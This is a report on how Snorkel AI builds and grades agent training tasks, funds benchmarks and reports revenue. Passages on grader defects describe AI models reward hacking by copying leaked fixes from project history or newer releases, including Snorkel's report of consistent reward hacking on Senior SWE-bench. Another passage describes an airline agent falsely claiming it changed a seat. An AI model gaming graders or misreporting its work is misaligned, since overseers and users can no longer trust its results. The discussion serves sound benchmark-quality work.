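Ratner said on the podcast Chain of Thought that a complete agent task includes a prompt, an environment, a rubric, a verifier and sometimes a reference solution, which is an example of good work. He said a supplier should develop the task and the environment together because each depends on the other.

### One coding task from start to finish

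In a hypothetical training task, an online shop sometimes charges customers twice because its program treats a slow response from the payment service as a failed charge and sends the charge again. The model has to find the cause and fix it without breaking refunds. Snorkel describes most of the steps for building a task like this in separate posts about different products.

An expert, in this case a software engineer who has worked on payments, first designs the problem. The expert has to know both the subject and where current models fail in it. Snorkel AI's product page *Datasets and environments that give frontier models domain expertise* describes this step in general terms, stating that custom projects begin with what the customer's model can't do and what would count as a correct result. Ratner said on the podcast that most of Snorkel's tasks are valuable only if they expose such gaps,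 and that customers sometimes pay only for that. He added that even experts may guess wrong about what will be hard for a model.

Engineers then build the simulated computer. It holds the shop's code, a database of made-up orders and a fake payment service that they can slow down. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy, so a model that damages the database doesn't affect the next attempt. Snorkel AI's *Introducing the Snorkel Agentic Coding Benchmark* (2026) describes this step for 100 coding tasks. Agents work in isolated environments, and experts check that the outside software each task relies on works reliably.

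Next, someone writes a reference solution. Here it could give every order a unique number, which lets the payment service recognize and ignore a repeated charge. The reference solution shows that the task is possible. The engineers can also check their tests against it, since a test that rejects it must be wrong. Snorkel says people validate the reference solution for every task in its coding benchmark.

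For larger simulated workplaces, Snorkel uses AI agents it calls oracle agents. They receive the intended workflow in advance and carry it out from start to finish, according to Snorkel AI's *Enterprise environments and training AI agents for real-world workflows*. A successful run proves that at least one route to the answer exists.

The task also needs tests and a rubric. One test places an order while the payment service is slow and checks that the customer is charged only once. This test fails on the original program and should pass after the repair. Other tests, such as one for refunds, already pass and should still pass after the repair. The rubric covers what the tests miss. Snorkel's coding tasks have both tests and rubrics, and the rubrics cover the agent's steps as well as its final result.

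Several models then attempt the task, usually more than once each. Snorkel's benchmark gives them at most 30 minutes. If every attempt succeeds, the task is probably too easy, and if every attempt fails, it may be too hard or broken. In its workplace environments, Snorkel also compares the models' conclusions, because capable agents may work differently but should reach the same defensible answer. If they keep disagreeing, a record may be missing or two rules may conflict, so Snorkel sends the task to experts.

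Reviewers examine failures to find out whether the model or the task was at fault. An attempt counts as a real failure if it stops the double charges but breaks refunds, but not if it fails because the database never started. In September 2026, Snorkel AI reported that it had traced every failure in 200 attempts at 24 expert-made tasks to a root cause. Developers can also use real failures to decide what to build next. In its January analysis, Snorkel found that Gemini 3 Pro often ran into errors because it moved on before checking whether its earlier commands had worked.

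Finally, someone accepts the task, sends it back for repair or drops it. Snorkel documents this step less than the others. Snorkel AI's *Why coding agents need better data, evals, and environments* (2026) lists "repair workflows" among the things a good benchmark needs, but doesn't give the share of tasks that need repair. That share may be high across the industry. The founder of one environment company told Epoch AI that stopping models from cheating a grader takes many rounds of changes.

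### How an attempt gets its score

For the online shop, the rubric might have three criteria. Suppose an attempt meets the first and the third.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair prevents the second charge instead of refunding it later | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| The agent reproduced the fault before changing the code | 3 | No | 0 |
| The agent explained the change well enough for another engineer to check it | 2 | Yes | 2 |

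The attempt earns 7 of 10 points, for a reward of 0.7. The weights affect what the model learns. If the explanation were worth 8 points instead of 2, an agent could earn more by explaining a bad repair well than by making a good one.

In its workplace environments, Snorkel checks the agent's answer, the resulting state of the records, whether the agent respected safety rules and permissions, and how it went about the work. Adding up points doesn't suit every requirement, because a correct answer can't make up for a wrong state or a safety violation. A grader that read only the conversation would pass the airline agent in Snorkel's example, which tells a customer it has changed a seat while the database still shows the old one.

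A verifier program is fast and gives the same score every time, but it works only for tasks with a definite right answer. No simple program can judge whether an explanation is clear, or whether a legal memo addresses the strongest objection. Snorkel AI's *The right tool for the job* recommends human experts for subtle or safety-critical judgments, although they are slow and expensive and tend to disagree. A language model can score thousands of answers quickly, but its scores can change with the wording of its instructions, and it may fail in subjects where its training is weak. Developers can also train a reward model on past human judgments to predict the score a person would give, but this requires many judgments, and the model can pick up the reviewers' biases.

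People can't score every attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning. Eight attempts at each of 2,000 tasks produce 16,000 attempts to grade. At ten minutes each, grading them would take one person about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. So experts write the criteria, software applies them, and people check a sample. Snorkel AI's *Scaling trust* (2025) describes this arrangement, in which model judges do most of the grading and human reviewers check their work.

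Long tasks need more elaborate rubrics. PaperBench, a test of whether AI agents can reproduce published research, arranges its criteria as a tree. The overall goal is divided repeatedly until each item is a simple check, such as whether the code ran or whether a result matched the paper. Every item has a weight, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished job. For example, completing half of a branch worth 40% of the total adds 20 percentage points to the agent's score. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write with one of that paper's authors, according to Snorkel AI's *The science of rubric design* (2025).

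### When reviewers disagree

If two experts apply the same rubric to the same answers and reach different verdicts, a model trained on those verdicts gets conflicting feedback. The simplest measure of consistency is how often the experts agree, but some agreement happens by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. Suppose two reviewers each pass 70 of 100 answers and agree on 84. They would be expected to agree on 58 by chance, so kappa is (84 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.62.

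| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 62 | 8 |
| First reviewer fails | 8 | 22 |

If they had each passed 70% of the 100 answers at random, both would have passed about 49 (0.7 × 0.7) and both would have failed about 9 (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on about 58 by chance. They actually agreed on 84, which is 26 more than chance. Agreeing on all 100 would have been 42 more than chance. Kappa is 26 divided by 42, or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

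The correction can be large. If each reviewer passed 90 answers instead of 70, they would agree on 82 by chance, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of only 0.11.

In *RIFT*, a paper mostly by Snorkel staff, Qi, Dickens and colleagues (2026) had three experts check rubrics for eight kinds of defect. Pairs of experts agreed 87% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.64. Raw agreement was 93.3% for two of the defects, but kappa was 0.86 for one and 0.74 for the other. The defect with the lower kappa seems to be the rarer one, and experts who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance.

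Snorkel treats disagreement as a sign that the rubric may need work. In *Better data is built, not collected*, Snorkel AI promises to settle every disagreement and use the decision to improve the rubric. Deutscher likewise reports that inconsistent criteria are usually the cause when two reviewers score an answer differently.

In the online shop's rubric, one reviewer might accept a two-line summary as an adequate explanation while another wants the reason for the fault. Snorkel could rewrite the criterion to require that the explanation name the cause of the double charge and list the changed files. In a 2025 post on rubric design, Snorkel recommends having reviewers grade the same AI answers before and after a rubric is revised. Because the answers haven't changed, higher agreement should come from the new wording, though reviewers may also remember the answers, or the wording may fit only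 those examples. Snorkel advises setting some answers aside for a final test, which guards against at least the second problem.

Snorkel says that in some projects, agreement between model judges and human reviewers rose by 30 to 50% after it refined the rubric. It doesn't say how many projects, or whether it means percent or percentage points. If agreement started at 60%, a 30% increase would bring it to 78%, while a 30-point increase would bring it to 90%. The same post cites a much larger improvement, from 37.3% to 93.95%, but that result comes from MultiChallenge, another team's test of long conversations, and compares a model judge without a rubric to one with a rubric.

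Better wording can't remove every disagreement. HealthBench, a test of AI medical advice, used 262 physicians chosen from 1,021 candidates, partly for their ability to write clear criteria. The physicians still agreed only 55 to 75% of the time. The paper suggests that unclear criteria might be one reason, along with differences in specialty and risk tolerance. Doctors can reasonably differ over when a patient should go to a hospital, and a rubric that forces the same verdict could hide a real medical question.

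Reviewers can agree almost perfectly on a measure that reveals little about an answer's quality, such as whether it has more than 200 words. Snorkel's post therefore sets a second goal, that the scores match what the customer wants.

### Why difficulty has to fit the model

Many developers train models by comparing several attempts at the same task. Epoch AI names GRPO as an example of such a method. In a simple version, a successful attempt scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and the method subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so the successes end up with 0.75 and the failures with -0.25. Training then makes the successful behavior more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every attempt ends up with zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

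The chance of a mixed group depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts succeed with probability p⁸ and all eight fail with probability (1 - p)⁸. The chance of a mixed result is what remains:

1 - p⁸ - (1 - p)⁸

| Success rate on the task | Chance that eight attempts give mixed results |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 70% | 94% |
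| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The people Epoch AI interviewed wanted tasks within a similar range. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. More attempts make harder tasks usable. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts give mixed results about 15% of the time, while 64 attempts do so about 73% of the time but use eight times as much computing. One interviewee said a lab might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Such a task still gives plenty of mixed results, so a lab that discards it is probably making room for harder tasks from which the model can learn more.

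A task that no model solves is risky to buy because it may be impossible. One founder wanted proof that another expert had solved such a task without seeing the answer. A lab may still want a few of these tasks, since a model that improves on easier ones can start to solve the harder ones later in training.

Rubrics help with hard tasks because they give partial credit. Eight failed repairs might get scores such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 instead of all getting zero, so the training method can compare them. But the model may get better at earning the easy points and never learn to complete the task.

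A badly chosen task can waste more than its price, because the lab also pays for the computing used to train on it. Most of the prices Epoch AI heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimated that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training.

Tasks also lose value as models improve. Suppose a model solves a task half the time when a lab buys it and 99% of the time a few months later. The chance of a mixed result has fallen from 99% to 8%, even though the task is the same. Tests become less useful in a similar way. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench project, to which Snorkel contributes, wanted version 3.0 to have tasks that the best models would solve at most 30% of the time at release. By November the top score was 42.7%, according to the leaderboards on Snorkel AI's *We build the data that pushes the frontier*,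 and the project was already on version 4.1.

Snorkel has also released a second version of its own coding benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 led the first in January with 58%, and GPT-6 Astra led the second in November with 47.6%. The scores aren't directly comparable because the first version used pass@5, which usually counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, while the second used pass@1, which is based on single attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 16% of single attempts would score 58% on pass@5.

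### Common defects in tasks and graders

Some tests reject correct work. Suppose the reference solution for the online shop calls its unique number "order_key", and a test looks for that name. A model that calls it "payment_id" would fail even if customers no longer paid twice, and training would discourage a good repair. The test should check how many times the customer paid, which doesn't depend on the number's name. The reference solution always passes, so it won't expose this defect. Reviewers have to read failed attempts and judge whether any should have passed.

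Other graders accept work that doesn't complete the task. If a rubric for a research report gives most of its points for having ten citations and a summary, a model can learn to add irrelevant citations. Earning a reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. Epoch AI's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality.

Models can also cheat by finding leaked answers. Many coding tasks start from a real bug in a public program and restore the code to its state before the fix. If the engineers leave the project's later history on the simulated computer, a model can look up the fix and copy it. A model with internet access can also copy the fix from a newer version of the program. This happened on Senior SWE-bench, a coding test whose development Snorkel led. Beside the top entry, Claude Opus 5.5, Snorkel noted that it had found consistent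 reward hacking, such as copying fixes from newer releases, and had removed five tasks from the score.

A model may also know the answer from its earlier training. Snorkel tries to prevent this by inventing company rules that differ from normal practice. In its simulated insurance company, any driver under 25 needs a manager's approval. If a 23-year-old with a clean record applies for a policy, an agent that relies on general knowledge might approve it. The agent should refer the application to a manager, but it can learn this only by looking up the company's rules. The environment it must search has more than 50 database tables, 100 documents and 47 tools.

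Sometimes the environment itself doesn't work. One lab researcher complained to Epoch AI that many suppliers use AI to put together buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Wright, who works on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, warns in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026) that a broken harness, the software that runs the model in its environment, can make the model worse. The post's introduction lists other common complaints about suppliers, including that they don't employ subject experts and don't read the models' attempts, which is how they would find most of these defects.

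### An audit of rubrics

Qi and colleagues measured how common such defects are in five public collections of rubrics, two written by people and three produced by AI systems. The collections covered tasks such as following instructions, writing code and doing research. Three experts read rubrics and described what was wrong with them, then revised their list of defects over four rounds until no new kinds appeared. A rubric could have several defects at once.

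| Defect | Human-written rubrics | AI-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Too strict, or aimed at the wrong goal | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Vague terms, such as "clear" or "appropriate" | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Leaves out something the task asked for | 47.4% | 36.7% |
| Requires checking facts but gives no way to do it | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Bundles several requirements together | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Counts the same thing twice | 26.3% | 23.3% |
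| Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Easy to satisfy without doing the task well | 0.0% | 13.3% |

People mostly wrote rubrics that were precise but too narrow, while AI systems wrote vaguer ones that were easier to game. The paper concludes that AI should draft rubrics for broad coverage and experts should correct them. Snorkel sells something close to this, so the company has an interest in the conclusion, but the pattern in the figures supports it.

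The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with 19 human-written rubrics and 30 AI-written ones, so one rubric would change a human figure by about five points. The difference in strictness is large enough to take seriously, but finding no easily gamed rubrics among the human-written ones doesn't mean people never write them. The rubrics came from public research collections, so the audit doesn't show how often Snorkel's commercial rubrics have these defects.

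Some of the defects may do little harm. In two of the AI-written collections, a model judge's choices could be compared with people's preferences. Rubrics had an average of 3.66 defects when the judge disagreed with people and 3.15 when it agreed. The correlation between defects and disagreement is statistically significant but weak, at 0.16.

The paper also tested whether AI could find the defects. Gemini 3 Pro, taking a majority vote over five tries, scored 0.925 out of 1 at spotting vague wording. Both it and GPT-5.2 scored zero at spotting rubrics that were easy to satisfy without doing the task. The sample probably had only about four such rubrics, but missing all of them is a bad sign because buyers worry about this defect most.

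### How people and software divide the work

In April 2026, Ratner estimated on the podcast that 40 to 50% of the time spent creating a data point or environment goes into review and quality control, which he called "basically labeling". A reviewer who marks an attempt as correct or a task as broken is choosing a label, much as Snorkel's old labeling functions did. *Every AI Agent Has an Evaluation Gap* (Bronsdon, 2026), the episode's web page, describes the estimate more broadly, as the share of Snorkel's "data work" that is still review and labeling. Ratner's estimate was off-the-cuff and concerned work done to Snorkel's own quality standard. It also doesn't show review's share of the cost, because a specialist's hour is far more expensive than an hour of computing and Ratner didn't separate the time people spend on review from the time software spends on it.

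Software can generate many tasks from what the experts write. In the insurance environment, experts supply "seed" files that set out the company's rules, documents and workflows, and software generates the rest, including 2,000 tasks and the attempts that test them. Coding usually offers less scope for this. Epoch AI found that a simulated office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly has just one, so a new coding task often needs its own code, setup and tests.

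Ratner argues that neither people nor software can build the tasks and environments alone. Even excellent experts can't reliably predict where a model will fail, so they need software to test their ideas. A model also can't write its own training material in a subject it doesn't know, just as a student who knows nothing about ancient Sumerian religion can't write a good course on it. He allows some exceptions, such as using a large model to teach a smaller one. His comparison fits specialist knowledge better than programming or mathematics, where a model can try many answers and a program can identify the correct ones.

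Managing the experts may be harder than finding them. One founder told Epoch AI that the biggest bottleneck in the business was maintaining quality while producing more. A researcher at a smaller AI developer wondered how suppliers could be sure their contractors weren't having language models write the tasks. If they were, the buyer would pay expert prices for tasks its own models could have written.

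## What evidence shows that such data improves AI models?

Public research supports most of the claim that training on expert-made tasks improves a model. Snorkel has published a little evidence that its own tasks do so, but nobody seems to have publicly tested whether they improve a model more than a rival's would. A lab that buys Snorkel's data is relying on all three claims.

### Training on tasks with tests or rubrics

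Coding gives the clearest results because a program can score every attempt. In *DeepSWE* (2025), Luo, Jain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 4,500 coding tasks. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects, rose from about 23% to 42%. They left out training tasks from the projects that the benchmark uses, so the model couldn't have improved just by memorizing those projects' code. But the test still involved the same kind of work as the training.

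For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions. In one version a judge model scored each answer with a rubric, and in the other it gave only an overall grade. The rubric version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, the test of medical advice, so a score of 0.30 would become about 0.39. A similar experiment with science questions gave a 7% relative gain on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, although the training used written answers. Scale sells this kind of data and had an interest in the result.

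Gains from training on one kind of task don't always carry over to others. For its V3.2 model, DeepSeek used AI to generate 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. Reinforcement learning on these tasks alone improved the model's results on three outside tests of tool use, but reinforcement learning on only coding and web search did not. A lab that wants a model to handle hospital paperwork therefore can't count on coding tasks alone, which is a reason to buy data in many fields.

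These studies are better evidence for the training method than for the value of using experts. Software turned public code changes into the DeepSWE tasks, language models wrote most of Scale's rubrics, and AI agents built DeepSeek's environments. Scale's researchers came closest to testing what experts contribute. They found that a language model wrote better rubrics when it had a good reference answer, and that these rubrics did about as well as ones written by physicians. Expert knowledge seems to help, but an expert may be able to provide it by writing one good answer instead of a whole rubric.

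### What Snorkel has published about its own data

Snorkel's most striking result is in finance. In a post written with Berkeley researchers, Snorkel AI reported that a model with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, outperformed one with 235 billion because it had "the right data". But small models trained for one task often outperform large general models at that task, so a lab would learn more by training its own model with and without Snorkel's data and comparing the results. Snorkel also built the finance environment, so it helped choose the test.

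Another Snorkel paper, *Learning from Less*, accepted at the 2026 MLSys conference, studied reinforcement learning for small models with little data, using puzzles about counting, graphs and spatial reasoning. Models trained on a mixture of easy and hard puzzles needed as few as a fifth as many examples as models trained on easy ones. This supports Snorkel's emphasis on choosing the right difficulty. However, a computer program generated the puzzles, so the paper doesn't test the expert-made data that Snorkel sells to labs.

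The company's older papers had stronger comparisons, but they evaluated labeling functions. Most of Snorkel's recent research measures models without trying to improve them. Its simulated insurance company, for instance, shows where agents fail at underwriting. To show that such tasks are good training material, Snorkel could train a model on half of them, then test it on the other half and on someone else's insurance benchmark.

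Snorkel's customers may have run experiments like this. Ratner said on Chain of Thought that Snorkel works with "pretty much all the major frontier labs" and keeps their data private. If labs try a small batch before placing a large order, repeat orders would be decent evidence that the data helps, though indirect, since a lab may also reorder because a supplier delivers on time when others are fully booked.

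Ratner called Snorkel's quality standard "uniquely high" on the podcast, but his company sells the data, and no public study appears to compare it with a competitor's. A fair comparison would require training the same model on each supplier's tasks, spending the same amount on each, and using a test that neither supplier had made. An outside researcher would struggle to obtain the data, since much of it is custom work under confidentiality. A lab with several suppliers could easily do the comparison but would have little reason to tell its competitors which supplier's data worked better.

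### Snorkel's part in Terminal-Bench

Snorkel has more results from its work on public benchmarks. The best known is Terminal-Bench, which tests whether agents can do a job by typing commands into a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. The first version came out in May 2025 and the second by that November, according to the blog post *State of Benchmarks*. Ratner described Snorkel's role in version 2.0, which had 89 tasks, as a collaboration with the Terminal-Bench team.

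Snorkel contributes to the project but doesn't run it. Version 3.0 belongs to the Laude Institute and Harbor, which makes software for running such tests. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, Snorkel staff supplied data and research, and one of them, Justin Bauer, was also a reviewer.

Snorkel AI (2026) announced in July that version 2.1, which came between those versions, corrected 28 tasks, equal to nearly a third of the 89 in version 2.0, and introduced continuous checking. That is a high share for a test that labs use to advertise their models, and it shows why benchmarks need maintenance after release.

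### The Open Benchmarks Grants

Snorkel launched the Open Benchmarks Grants in February 2026 with a $3 million commitment. The program helps academic and open-source teams build tests that anyone can use. More than 100 groups had applied by early April, and in July Snorkel spoke of "hundreds" of applications.

One of the first projects, Agents' Last Exam, had more than 1,500 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, with a target of 5,000. More than 300 experts had helped write and check the tasks. Another, OSWorld 2.0, tests agents on 108 long computer jobs that involve websites and desktop programs. A third, SlopCode Bench, measures how code gets worse as an agent keeps modifying its own work.

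On October 7, 2026, Snorkel raised the commitment to $30 million. Snorkel AI's *$30M for the next wave of open benchmarks* reports more than 25 benchmarks funded or in development across a dozen institutions. The larger program also has a fellowship for researchers and a "red team" that looks for weaknesses in other people's benchmarks, such as leaked answers and graders that a model can trick. The team reports its findings to the benchmark's builders first.

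The $30 million is probably mostly services. The July version of Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions* ruled out cash, included computing credits from partner companies, and defined any stated grant amount as the "estimated value of services", but Snorkel's July press release listed "funding" among the benefits. The October page again offers expert data, staff time and computing. It doesn't mention cash grants or set a date for providing the full amount.

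If Snorkel values a dataset at its usual price of, say, $100,000 but can make it for $60,000, $30 million of data for the program would cost the company $18 million. The help may still be worth more to a research team than the same amount in cash, since a doctoral student with a grant would find it hard to recruit and manage twenty physicians.

The July terms let researchers keep ownership of what they made but required them to release it under a license that let anyone use and modify it. Snorkel asked for an acknowledgment, or co-authorship where its staff had earned it. It could also end a team's participation at any time.

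### What a test on 26 tasks can establish

Snorkel's comparison of Claude Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 shows how much, and how little, a small test can establish. The company gave each model five attempts at 30 coding tasks. It discarded attempts that failed because of a fault in the environment or in the connection to the model, then kept the 26 tasks on which both models had at least three valid attempts. In *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1*, Jonathan Schlosser and Ankit Aich give these results:

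| Measure | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single attempt, averaged over tasks | 53.1% | 71.4% |
| Valid attempts that passed | 58 of 106 | 85 of 121 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 18 | 21 |
| Tasks solved on every valid attempt | 6 | 15 |

The 26 tasks stand in for all the similar tasks that Snorkel could have chosen, and a different 26 would have given different scores. For a score p on n tasks, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the score, is at most:

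√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error for Fable 5.1 is √(0.531 × 0.469 / 26), or about 9.8 percentage points. Roughly doubling it gives a 95% margin of 19 points either way. The margin for Fable 5.2 is 17 points. The true scores could be from 34 to 72% for Fable 5.1 and from 54 to 89% for Fable 5.2. These are the widest plausible margins, because the formula treats every task as one that a model either always passes or always fails. Reducing the margin to 5 points could take nearly 400 tasks.

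The models may differ in ability even though their ranges overlap. Both attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task is a better test. Both models solved 16 tasks at least once, Fable 5.2 alone solved five, Fable 5.1 alone solved two, and three went unsolved. If the models were equally good, each of the seven tasks that only one model solved would be like a coin toss. A split of 5 to 2 or wider would then happen about 45% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

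But the measure ignores how often each model succeeded, which is where Fable 5.2 had its clearest advantage. It solved 15 tasks on every valid attempt, compared with six for Fable 5.1, even though it had more valid attempts and so more chances to fail. A plausible reason, which Snorkel found, is that Fable 5.1 often lost nearly finished work to errors such as a failed attempt to write a large file, while Fable 5.2 recovered from 77 of the 90 mistakes that reviewers recorded. The gap shrank from 18 points to about 12 when each model had three tries per task, as one would expect if Fable 5.1's main problem was unreliability.

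The 227 attempts are not independent, because five attempts at one database problem provide evidence mostly about that problem. Counting them as independent would shrink the margin of error on the difference to about 12 points and make the result look more certain than it is.

How discarded attempts are counted can also change a result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives an extreme case from another company's tests. Claude Fable 5 scored about 93% on graduate-level science questions when an older model answered the questions it refused, but only 56% when refusals counted as failures. In Snorkel's test, the discarded attempts don't change the order of the two models. On the 26 tasks, 24 of Fable 5.1's 130 attempts were discarded, as were nine of Fable 5.2's. If all 24 had passed and all nine had failed, Fable 5.2 would still lead by 65% to 63%.

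So Fable 5.2 did better on these tasks and is probably better at similar ones, but its real advantage could be much smaller or larger than 18 points. Results from other small tests are also uncertain. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, ran each task in its own benchmark three times. Fable 5.1 completed about 95% of the tasks in preliminary runs but "got unlucky in the official run". By contrast, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives margins of error of about 6 points for each model, so the 20-point lead is hard to explain by chance.

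The test compares two finished models, and Anthropic could have changed many things between them, so even a perfect measurement of the gain would not show whether Snorkel's training data contributed to it. That would require knowing whether Anthropic had bought Snorkel's tasks and how the new model would have performed without them.

### Selling training data and funding the tests

According to Snorkel AI's grants page, several leading labs, including OpenAI with GPT-6 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 5.5, cited benchmarks the company supports when they launched new models in September 2026. Labs want to raise the scores they advertise, and Snorkel sells the kind of tasks that can help them do so.

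Snorkel could influence which weaknesses AI labs work on, then sell them data to address those weaknesses. For example, if it supported a new test of hospital billing and every leading model scored 20%, labs would want billing tasks to train on, and Snorkel already has the experts and software to make them. The test could still be accurate, and hospitals could benefit from the improvement. A worse possibility is that a supplier sells training tasks so similar to a test that scores rise without much improvement in real work. There is no public evidence that Snorkel has done this.

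Snorkel is fairly open about the link between benchmarks and training. It describes benchmarks as tools "that frontier labs hill-climb on", meaning labs keep adjusting their models to raise the scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads the grants program, wrote in Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks should shape the frontier, not just measure it* (2026) that a lasting benchmark should be easy to adapt for training.

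Two Snorkel AI job advertisements also suggest a commercial purpose. The *Research Partnerships Manager* would be in charge of the grants program's "go-to-market motion", a business term for bringing a product to customers, though here it may mean little more than planning launches and publicity. The advertisement for a *Director, Research* is more revealing, because the person hired is expected to track new benchmarks and "tie back to the dataset portfolio".

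The program's steering committee isn't clearly independent either. The grants page identifies one of its six members, Chris Ré, as a Snorkel co-founder. It lists another, Fred Sala, only as a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, but he is also Snorkel's chief scientist, according to Snorkel AI's research page. That page also lists the other four among the company's technical advisors and affiliates. Some of the supported projects have ties to committee members: SlopCode Bench came from Sala's lab, and committee member Ludwig Schmidt helps lead Terminal-Bench 3.0. The grants page has no rule for members whose own projects are under review, though in a small field the best judges and the best applicants often know each other.

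Snorkel also ranks models made by companies it does business with. OpenAI, for example, lists Snorkel as a partner. If Ratner is right that nearly every major lab is a customer, Snorkel has less reason to favor any one of them, but it still has a reason to avoid making them all look bad.

The company's main argument for the grants is that AI has improved faster than people's ability to measure it. Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI*, the post that launched the program, argued that academic and open-source teams often lack the resources to build the tests that agents now need. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) supports this, reporting that good tests of models' security skills were becoming too expensive to build and that some testers had only days to examine a model before its release. Without money or help from data companies, some useful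 benchmarks might not exist.

Ratner has also answered the complaint about "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on a test without making it more useful. He compared it to studying for the exam instead of learning the subject. He argued that it doesn't make public benchmarks worthless, and that developers should use private tests alongside them. This is a reasonable defense of benchmarks, but it doesn't address whether a company that sells training data should help choose them.

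Openness is a better answer, because anyone can inspect the tasks in an open benchmark, rerun them and report mistakes, whoever paid for the work. But people inspecting the tasks can't see which training tasks a lab bought before its score rose, and publishing the benchmark tasks makes them easier to train on. Snorkel could reduce the conflict of interest by giving outsiders a majority on the steering committee and letting a group that sells no data keep some test tasks secret. It could also disclose when a lab in one of its rankings has bought training data in the same field, though its customers might not agree.

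## What does the $375 million figure measure, and how does the $3.5 billion price compare?

In a blog post that Deutscher quotes, Ratner announced a run rate of $375 million, or about $31 million a month, and wrote that Snorkel had "grown over 18 times" since launching its data service nearly a year earlier. Dividing $375 million by 18 gives a starting run rate of about $21 million a year, or $1.7 million a month. To grow that much in twelve months, revenue would have had to rise by an average of 27% a month.

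張 and 中财网, reporting on Ratner's interview with Reuters, both put the run rate above $350 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. This is consistent with the blog post's figure of $375 million, which is 18.75 times $20 million. At 27% growth a month, Snorkel would have gone from $350 million to $375 million in about nine days, so Ratner may have given Reuters a slightly older number. But the figures all seem to come from Ratner or his company, so their agreement doesn't confirm them.

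### How a month becomes a year

A run rate is typically based on the past month, according to The Information, a technology news site, but Ratner's sentence doesn't specify which period he used. His remark that Snorkel crossed the mark "this week" suggests a running total, perhaps for the last 30 days. The figure could also include signed orders that Snorkel hadn't yet delivered.

The choice of period makes a big difference for a company growing this fast. If Snorkel's revenue really did grow by 27% every month and the latest month brought in $31 million, the company could have reported any of these figures:

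| Period | Revenue in the period | Scaled to a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Latest month | $31 million | $375 million |
| Latest three months | $75 million | $300 million |
| Latest twelve months | $138 million | $138 million |

If revenue had instead grown by the same number of dollars each month, the twelve-month total would be about $213 million. The total would be below $138 million if a few very large orders had arrived near the end of the period. In any of these cases, Snorkel took in far less than $375 million in the year before the announcement.

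Mercor's figures show how wide the gap can be. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*, reports that co-founder Brendan Foody said annualized revenue had passed $2 billion in June 2026. But Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, report from financial documents that Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of the year. Doubling that gives about $1.2 billion. Both figures can be right, because at a $2 billion rate June would have brought in $167 million, and the other five months would have averaged $89 million.

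The documents also put the half-year figure 70% above revenue for all of 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives a run rate of $760 million at the end of 2025, about 2.1 times that revenue. If the same ratio held for Snorkel, its revenue in the year before its announcement was just under $180 million.

### Which revenue grew eighteenfold

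Ratner's claim of eighteenfold growth more naturally refers to the whole company, since he says "we", though 張 applies it to the data service alone. The arithmetic also supports the company-wide reading. If the service had brought in half of the original $20 million, eighteenfold growth would have taken it from $10 million to $180 million, and the remaining $195 million would have had to come from Snorkel's older business, which the company was cutting back. The claim could apply to the service alone only if the service already brought in nearly all of Snorkel's revenue at the start.

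A new service also has no revenue when it launches, so growth "since launching" must be measured from another baseline, most obviously the company's total revenue at the time. If that was the baseline, the service itself grew more than eighteenfold, because some of the original $20 million came from software.

Growth this fast is unusual, but Mercor, a direct rival, has matched it. According to Sacra, Mercor's annualized revenue rose 22-fold, from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later. Ratner's claim is therefore plausible, although nobody outside Snorkel has published evidence for it.

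### An outside estimate of $148 million

*Snorkel AI revenue, valuation & funding*, a page on GetLatka, a website that collects figures on software companies, lists revenue of $148 million for October 2025. Growth from there to $375 million would be about 2.5-fold, which would still be impressive for one year but is far less than eighteenfold.

The $148 million figure is weak evidence. GetLatka marks it "source not recorded", and it is about seven times the run rate reported in the Reuters interview for roughly the same date. GetLatka's other entries also seem unreliable. It labels the $375 million "annual revenue", although it is a run rate, and in mid-October 2026, three weeks after the financing, the page still listed Snorkel's valuation as $1.3 billion.

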